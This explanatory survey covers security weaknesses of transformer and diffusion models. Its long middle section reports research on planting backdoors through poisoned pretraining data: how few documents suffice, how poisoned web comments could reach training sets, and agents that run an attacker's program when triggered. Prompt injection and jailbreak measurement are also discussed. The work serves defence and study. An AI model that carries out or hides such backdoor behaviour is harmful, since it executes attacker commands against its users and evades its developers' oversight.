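# Security vulnerabilities of transformer and diffusion models, from training to deployment

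## How the two kinds of model work and where they can be attacked

Transformer language models mainly generate text, and diffusion models mainly generate images. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, chooses one, and repeats the process. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains, usually guided by a written prompt. Developers train both kinds on very large collections of text and images, mostly from the web, and then offer the trained models through a chat window, a programming interface or a downloadable file.

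Like all software, these systems have ordinary bugs. They also have weaknesses that come from what they learn and how they learn it, which are studied in the field of adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. They also point out that the common learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers can often give. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

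### A sentence on its way through a transformer

A tokenizer, a small program outside the neural network, first cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. In "The cat sat", each word is one token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared by English and German. A table then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of learned numbers (512 in that first model). The model adds a second list that encodes the token's position, because the next operation by itself ignores order.

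That operation is attention, which lets each position draw information from other positions, weighted by computed relevance. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query of one token multiplied with the key of another gives a score for how much the other token matters to it, and the value is what the other token then contributes. With the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, and with d as the length of a key, the whole operation reads:

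Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Dividing the scores by √d beforehand keeps them moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push softmax into a range where the training signal almost vanishes.

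This example uses invented numbers and vectors much shorter than real ones. Let d = 4, and let "sat" have the query (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "The", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "sat". The dot products of the query with these keys are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the new vector at "sat" is 0.09·(10, 0) + 0.67·(0, 10) + 0.24·(10, 10), or about (3.3, 9.1). The verb's new vector therefore draws mostly on its subject, "cat". A real model runs several such operations in parallel (eight in the original transformer), then passes the vector at each position through a small neural network, and repeats both steps in each layer.

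During training, a language model must not have access to the words it has to predict. The causal mask blocks access by setting every score between a token and a later token to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. Suppose that in "The cat sat", "cat" has scores of 1 for "The", 1 for itself and 3 for "sat". The mask reduces the weight on "sat" from 79% to zero, leaving "The" and "cat" with half each.

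After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. Suppose the vocabulary holds only "on", "down" and "quickly", with logits 3, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.35 if the text continued with "on" and 3.35 if it continued with "quickly". Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole collection. The loss is calculated the same way whether a sentence is true or false, and whether the text is a proverb or somebody's telephone number. One way to lower it is memorization, the storage of particular training examples in the weights.

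To generate text, the serving software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the server stores these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache makes long replies practical, but it also leaves a numerical trace of the conversation in the server's memory and makes response times depend on what is already cached.

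The developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page that the software fetched all enter the model as tokens of one sequence. The attention formula has no term for who wrote them, and this omission may matter more for security than anything else in the pipeline. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, can teach a model to treat these sources differently, but the result is a tendency rather than a hard rule. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as causing the model or the application around it to treat an attacker's content as instructions.

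### An image on its way through a latent diffusion model

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could yield images of high quality, and their recipe is the easiest to follow. During training the software takes an image x_0, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε in a proportion that depends on a step number t from 1 to 1,000:

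x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Each step s has a noise variance β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1−β_s) for all steps up to t. Ho and colleagues let β rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. From these settings one can work out how fast a picture disappears:

| Step t | ᾱ_t | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
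| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

At step 500, a light pixel of value 0.8 combined with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.28·0.8 − 0.96·0.5, or about −0.26, which is darker than mid-grey.

The denoiser is the network that learns to reverse this. It receives the noisy image and the step number and puts out an estimate of the noise, ε_θ. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

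L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Once the noise is known, the mixing formula can be solved for the original image, x_0. Any error in the noise estimate is about 3.4 times as large in the reconstructed image at step 500, and more than 150 times as large at step 1,000. Where noise dominates, the input contains almost no information about the image, so the picture has to come from what the network learned in training. The statistical derivation of the loss gives different steps different weights, but Ho and colleagues dropped those weights because the pictures came out better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a common measure of distance from real pictures fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

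Generation reverses this process. The software starts with pure noise and calls the denoiser 1,000 times. After each call, it subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise.

Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. To reduce this, they introduced latent diffusion, which runs the diffusion on a compressed representation of the image, called the latent. An encoder produces the latent, the denoiser works only on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives typical sizes. An image of 256 by 256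 pixels becomes a latent of 32 by 32 positions with 4 numbers each, which is 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. The noising formula and the loss stay the same, with the latent z replacing x. Developers need to train the encoder only once and can reuse it for many image models, which saves money but also gives an attacker one component that many models share.

A network called the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, roughly one per token. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the denoiser receives these vectors through cross-attention, in which image positions attend to the words of the prompt. The formula is the one above, except that the queries come from the image while the keys and values come from the text. A region of the latent where an ear is forming can put most of its attention weight on the word "cat". The model learns which words go with which shapes from pairs of images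 and captions, so anyone who can alter enough of those pairs can change what the model draws for a given word.

Most systems then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The method is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the software replaces the prompt with an empty one at random, with some fixed probability, so that a single network learns to denoise both with text and without. At generation time the software calls it both ways and combines the two estimates, where c is the prompt and w the guidance strength:

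ε̃ = (1+w)·ε_θ(z_t, c) − w·ε_θ(z_t)

If the estimate at some point is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.4 without, then w = 2 gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, which is larger than either estimate. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the other common form, the estimate without the prompt plus s times the difference between the two, which is the same formula with s = 1 + w. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that strong guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less because it pushes the result away from what the model would have drawn unprompted. Strong guidance should therefore also magnify a link between phrase and picture that the model learned from very few training images, or from doctored ones.

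### Where the two families overlap

For several years the denoiser was nearly always a U-Net, a network of local image filters (convolutions) that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a standard transformer could replace it. The model cuts the noisy latent into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens. With 2-by-2 patches, a 32-by-32 latent becomes 256 tokens. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that diffusion transformers have replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. *oboro* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as U-Net models, and Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video model Sora as transformer models.

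Some of these models keep cross-attention for the prompt. Others use joint attention, in which text and image tokens attend to one another, with separate weights for each kind of token. "Transformer" describes the network and "diffusion" describes what it learns to do, so a model can be both, as a growing number of image generators are.

### The stages of a model's life, and who can touch it

A model passes through many hands before anyone types a prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language-model system into eight stages, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, use data preparation, pretraining, post-training, deployment and use. A similar division into five fits image models as well:

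| Stage | What happens | Who can touch the model | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Crawlers and contractors gather text, images and captions | Anyone who can publish something that a crawler will copy | Poisoned, private or heavily duplicated material |
| Pretraining | The developer minimises the loss over the whole collection | The developer's staff and suppliers of computing | Memorization; hidden behaviour takes root |
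| Post-training and fine-tuning | Developers or customers train further on smaller, chosen datasets | Suppliers of examples and ratings; customers with fine-tuning access | Loss of safe behaviour; new backdoors |
| Distribution | Weights, adapters, tokenizer files and code go out to users | Anyone who uploads or alters a file | Tampered weights; malicious loading code |
| Serving | An operator runs the model, often with documents and tools attached | Users, authors of any text the model reads, observers of the network, the operator's staff | Prompt injection, extraction, side channels, exhausted resources |

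Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and that people can share separately from the model. LoRA is the most common kind.

An attack can begin at one stage and do its damage at another. Data poisoning changes the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, perhaps months later and in somebody else's product. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an attacker needs access both during training and when the model is used. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about predictive models such as classifiers, call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The consequences of an attack also depend on the stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be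 harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker knows

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody can learn users' data, private training examples, hidden instructions or the model's weights without authorization. Integrity means that the model and everything around it keep working correctly, from the documents the model retrieves to the actions it takes. Availability means that the service keeps working for its users at an affordable cost, even when someone floods it with requests or sends inputs that take a lot of computing to process.

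Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning specialists tend to say "privacy" where others say "confidentiality". Specialists use the word even for the theft of weights, which involves no personal data. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a category for misuse, meaning attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on harmful use. Misuse fits badly under the three traditional categories because the attacker is often the user, and the system may be working exactly as that user wishes.

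A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, can access and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, and in practice often works by sending queries and reading the replies. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. White-box tests assume an unusually strong attacker, and researchers run them to find out how much damage an attack could do. They can also be realistic, because every attacker has access to the weights once a developer publishes them.

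An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. Someone who poisons a web page may know nothing about the model later trained on it. A cloud engineer may know the whole system but be unable to change any training example.

### How to read an attack success rate

Most experiments report an attack success rate, which is in principle the share of attempts in which an attack produces its intended result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined published work on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and found that the rate is usually calculated per goal, not per attempt. In many papers, a harmful request that is tried fifty times and answered once counts as a success.

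This makes the number of attempts decisive. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^k. For p = 1%, that is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after a hundred and 98% after 392. The 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one published method scored 0.89 against a rival's 0.31 but was allowed 392 responses per request, while the rival was allowed only one. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unaltered requests fifty times each to a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success.

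A high success rate after many attempts can still matter, because an attacker who has downloaded the model can retry without risk. An attacker who sends a malicious email to a company may get only one or two attempts before being detected, so the single-attempt rate matters most in that case.

Whether an attack succeeded is often a matter of interpretation, so researchers commonly let another model judge it, and this judge's mistakes can also make the results misleading. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average, TPR·α + FPR·(1−α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, so the second system wrongly appears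 safer. These rates imply that the judge recognises 90% of real successes and miscounts 30% of failures on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

A test may not resemble anything that could happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in one widely used set of "harmful" requests, and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break them. Similarly, a backdoor in a small model that researchers trained for the purpose is evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about a commercial model many times its size. A test of a defence is more informative if the attacker knows about the defence and can adapt to it, since most real attackers would adapt.

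### Four possible sources of a weakness

Once someone has demonstrated an attack, researchers can look for its cause by asking whether the weakness would remain if the architecture, training objective, data, or serving software changed.

Architecture here means how the network computes, for example with attention over one shared sequence or with a U-Net's filters. The objective is what training optimizes, such as the next-token or denoising loss and, later, the preferences of human raters. The data supply covers where examples come from, how often they repeat and who can tamper with them. Serving software is everything that runs between the weights and the user. It determines what the interface returns, how the reply is sent and which documents and tools are connected to the model.

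Nobody can run all four changes as experiments on a commercial system, because retraining a large model costs too much. The answers are therefore mostly arguments, some of them rather shaky. The overlap between the two families helps a little. Diffusion models with a U-Net and those with a transformer share an objective but differ in architecture, so if both show a weakness, attention is probably not the cause. A language model and a diffusion transformer have similar architectures but different objectives. These comparisons are imperfect because the data usually differ as well.

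A vulnerability often has more than one source. Memorization, the clearest example, requires a loss that rewards exact reproduction, and it gets worse when the data contain the same passage or picture many times. Removing the duplicates may therefore prevent much of the memorization without changing the objective. The source also determines who can fix the vulnerability and how soon. An operator can change what an interface returns in an afternoon. A developer who finds the cause in the pretraining data may have to train a new model, and can do nothing about copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

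## A backdoor planted with 250 web documents

Whether an outsider can plant a backdoor in a language model by publishing web pages depends partly on how many pages it takes. Earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

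### Three doses in 72 models

The attacker in this threat model can add a fixed number of documents with any content to the training data, but has no other access.

Souly and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that an earlier study recommended for a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they separately tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the data. They trained three models per setting, 72 in total.

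Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and hundreds of random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers chose this attack because they could measure it on a pretrained model without fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average next-token loss. If every token had a probability of one in thirty, the perplexity would be 30. They compared continuations of 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was visibly degraded at that level.

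The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, and with 250 perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totaled 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest.

The number of documents needed is only nearly constant, since the curves for different model sizes do not coincide perfectly. In the charts from Anthropic's account of the study, which it helped conduct, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training with 250 documents. The smallest model began at about 75% and ended with the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap.

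### Why a count might matter more than a share

Nobody has established the mechanism, but the training objective suggests a partial explanation. A model that predicts fluent prose has a very high loss on each random token, and it can lower that loss by spreading its probabilities over many tokens once the trigger has appeared. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them reduces the poisoned share of the data but provides no examples of normal text following the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset this smaller share.

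They tested the idea more directly on Pythia, an openly published family of models with released checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. The backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also started from checkpoints trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. Each learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, so a fourfold increase in earlier clean training made no visible difference.

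When the researchers put more poison into each batch, however, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, and the researchers hypothesize that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This would fit the checkpoint experiment, where four batches of pure poison contained about 4,100 sequences, many more than 250. But that experiment used a different model and a different backdoor, so the comparison is loose.

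Results for fine-tuning were similar. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In curves the team fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same points.

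Further clean training weakened the backdoors in these smaller experiments. In Pythia, the attack's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, at a pace that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, poisoned at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Mock safety training, in which Pythia learned to answer German questions in English, also removed the backdoor almost completely. This training targeted exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced, which made the backdoor easier to remove. The 72 main runs, by contrast, favoured the attacker because the training data contained poison until the end and no realistic post-training followed.

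Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or extends to more harmful behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. It also argues that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular document into the training set, rather than by the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

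### From a comment form to the training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) took up that harder problem by exploiting sources that an attacker can identify in advance. Some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of stored files, so a person who buys an expired domain can change what later users of the dataset download. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its tokens. They equate this to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That figure looks high, because it implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in the later Dolma 3.

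Graf and colleagues studied the rest of the web. Their attacker posts comments on other people's pages without knowing which pages a developer will use. To reach the training set, a comment must pass three stages, and the researchers estimated the chance of each, given that the comment has passed the stages before it:

| Stage | How they estimated it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The page takes comments | Signs of comment software on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 0.034 |
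| The comment survives conversion to plain text | Simulated comments in place of real ones on archived pages | 0.719 |
| The page survives filtering | Simple rules (28.8% pass), a language check (40.4%) and a quality classifier (47.1%) | 0.055 |

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the final dataset, an attacker must therefore try about 250/0.0013, or 190,000, pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that feasible with automated posting.

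Most of the 190,000 attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments. An attacker who first looked for suitable pages would need only 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, successful posts. But only 23% of the comment pages in the study accept posts without an account, and an attacker restricted to those would have to try about 820,000 randomly chosen pages.

Graf and colleagues' study makes the attack look easier than it is. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would stop. They also sampled only pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so they did not account for the chance that the crawler never returns after a comment appears.

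The calculation also combines results from two different kinds of text. The threshold of 250 comes from documents of 1,680 tokens, most of it gibberish, while the survival rates come from readable questions and answers of about 37 words. 250 short comments may not be enough to plant the backdoor, and pages of gibberish may pass a quality classifier at a different rate.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues imitated this step by asking GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. The gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents, and an attack that teaches a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Another attack teaches a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Its answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger, which the backdoor needs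 to work, survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the artificial strings these backdoors depend on, but much less ordinary propaganda.

The attack has two other limits. When the researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often. Automatically placed advertisements, which also put a stranger's content on other people's pages, did not work either. None of the more than one million advertising slots in the archived pages contained an advertiser's text, because browsers load advertisements only after the page itself has arrived.

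### Command-line agents that kept the backdoor

Even if enough poison gets through into pretraining, the developer's post-training on privately chosen data might erase the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed poison through both stages. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

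The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would already appear on that company's machines. The study also compared two kinds of poisoned document. "Demonstrations" imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command, while "declarations" stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose. Declarations worked far better. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, they reached 92.7% after all post-training, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations.

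These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three runs, along with the rates for a single attempt:

| Parameters | File path, at least one of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least one of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
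| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Runs with the same settings differed widely. For the middle model and the file-path trigger, the rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Extra attempts also help less than they would if every prompt had the same chance of success. With a 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time, but the measured figure is 10.5%. The successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts, and an attacker whose victim makes a request outside that minority could try many times without success.

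The difference between the triggers may partly reflect the test. The file-path prompts were requests to set up a machine, and downloading and running a program is a natural response to such requests. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. They checked for false alarms on those unrelated tasks and on a standard set of terminal commands, and the poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command. But they did not check setup requests containing another company's path. Some of the 92.7% could therefore come from a tendency to give the attacker's command in response to setup requests in general.

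The backdoor survived post-training. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, average success rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, and hardly changed after that. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations, and fine-tuning on clean examples taught it to act on what it had learned from the poisoned data.

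The amount of poison, however, is far larger than in the attack by Souly and colleagues. 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times their 420,000. At roughly 200 tokens each, that is about half a million documents. Based on the estimate by Graf and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to get that many comments into a dataset.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, in single runs. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. This was the closest match to the token budget of Souly and colleagues. With 250 documents, the rate was zero in every run, including one with the largest model and the file-path trigger. Those 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens because they were much shorter than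 the ones Souly and colleagues used. Still, no experiment described here supports the claim that 250 web pages can plant a backdoor that makes a finished agent run an attacker's program.

Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived post-training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning.

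### Do larger models keep more of the poison, or less?

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less of the poisoning's effect after fine-tuning. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing claims that favoured the attacker's company over a rival. They compared the probability each model assigned to a favourable statement with the probability it assigned to the same statement with the names exchanged. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the preference for the attacker's company rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model (about 40% of the original effect) and 2.6 in the largest (about 14%).

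The amount of poison cannot explain that decline. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data and kept the share of poison fixed, so the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest and should have kept more if the amount were decisive. Hu and colleagues gave all three sizes the same data and the same poison. This makes their comparison of sizes cleaner, but it cannot separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its share of the data.

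The most likely explanation is that the models had to retain different things. A backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean data, so post-training rarely corrects the behavior. A general preference between two aircraft makers has no trigger and affects the probabilities of ordinary sentences, which training on ordinary conversations can shift back. Larger models may simply adapt more thoroughly to the new data, though neither study tested this.

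The form of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues wrote their claims as questions with answers, which resemble Hu and colleagues' demonstrations more than their declarations, and demonstrations left little trace after post-training in either experiment. The two measures also differ in sensitivity. A count of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts can detect a rare behaviour, while Graf and colleagues measured an average tilt between two statements. They used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, so a difference of one or two points between their larger models means little.

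I would not take the upward trend in Hu and colleagues as settled either, and their own low-dose runs give a reason for doubt.

Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents containing the rare string in the training data of models of all three sizes, with each dataset proportional to the model's size. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each result comes from a single run, and together they don't fit a pattern in which success rises steadily with model size or one in which a fixed number of documents works equally well at every size.

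### General loss of quality follows a different rule

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage, using larger shares of poison than most attack studies do. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

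Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Here the share does matter, and the exponent a determines how much. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage if a is 1 and a hundredth if a is 2.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. For a model with one weight θ, a clean loss of θ² and a poison loss of (θ−1)², training on a mixture with poison fraction ε minimises (1−ε)θ² + ε(θ−1)². The minimum is at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε², so 1% poison raises the clean loss by 0.0001 and 2% raises it by four times as much. Halder and colleagues prove that the same exponent holds for smooth losses around a well-defined optimum. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break these assumptions.

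Halder and colleagues' candidate explanation is the importance of rare, extreme examples. Suppose that training limits the influence of any example to a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the useful information in rare examples, so the error from limiting their influence shrinks as τ^(−β). It also lets poisoned examples have more influence, and the error from poison grows as ε·τ^γ. The two errors balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and because the loss depends on the square of the error, the damage grows as ε^(2β/(β+γ)). With β = 2 and γ = 1, the exponent is 4/3. The mathematics is exact for a simplified model. For language models, they assume that the length of training acts as the threshold.

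The effect of poisoned documents on general quality can depend on their share of the training data, even though a backdoor takes a near-constant number of them, because the two effects are measured on different text. Perplexity on clean data is averaged over text that never contains the trigger. A few hundred poisoned documents can determine what the model does after the trigger while barely changing that average. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model, so a developer who tracked only overall quality would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

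### Filtering the data and tracing its origin

The weakness exists because anyone can publish text on the web and the next-token loss rewards a model for learning any pattern in its training text, including a planted one. All the language models in these experiments were transformers, so the results cannot show whether another architecture would be safer. Developers are unlikely to give up next-token prediction, so the data is the obvious place to intervene.

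Filtering is harder because the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. If 1,000 similar documents reach a filter, the filter must remove more than 75% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 90% to leave only 100. If 10,000 reach it, it must remove more than 97.5% and 99%, respectively. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but the declarations of Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical notes, and a file path containing a company's name looks harmless.

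Developers can use provenance, the record of where a text came from, to guard against poisoned text without having to recognise it. Graf and colleagues propose that developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added material. WordPress, a widely used publishing system, runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter defaults there could close many comment forms at once. Graf and colleagues did not test these measures, and some have drawbacks, such as the loss of useful discussion when comments are stripped. The measures would not stop an attacker who publishes whole pages or buys an expired web address.

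Hu and colleagues expect some poisoned data to get through and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by confining the agent to a restricted environment or asking a person to approve risky actions. These checks work regardless of the trigger, because the attack has to end in a command software can inspect. They don't protect against a model that only repeats a planted opinion.

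Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the trained model. This helps only if the developer knows what to look for. A few hundred ordinary-looking documents are hard to find in a web-scale dataset, and scanning a trained model for an unknown trigger is itself a research problem.

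## Nightshade: altered images that mislead text-to-image training

Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, changes how text-to-image models respond to ordinary words, whereas a language-model backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. Artists run their pictures through the program before posting them online. It changes the pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. A model that trains on enough dog pictures altered this way starts to draw something else, such as cats, when a user asks for a dog.

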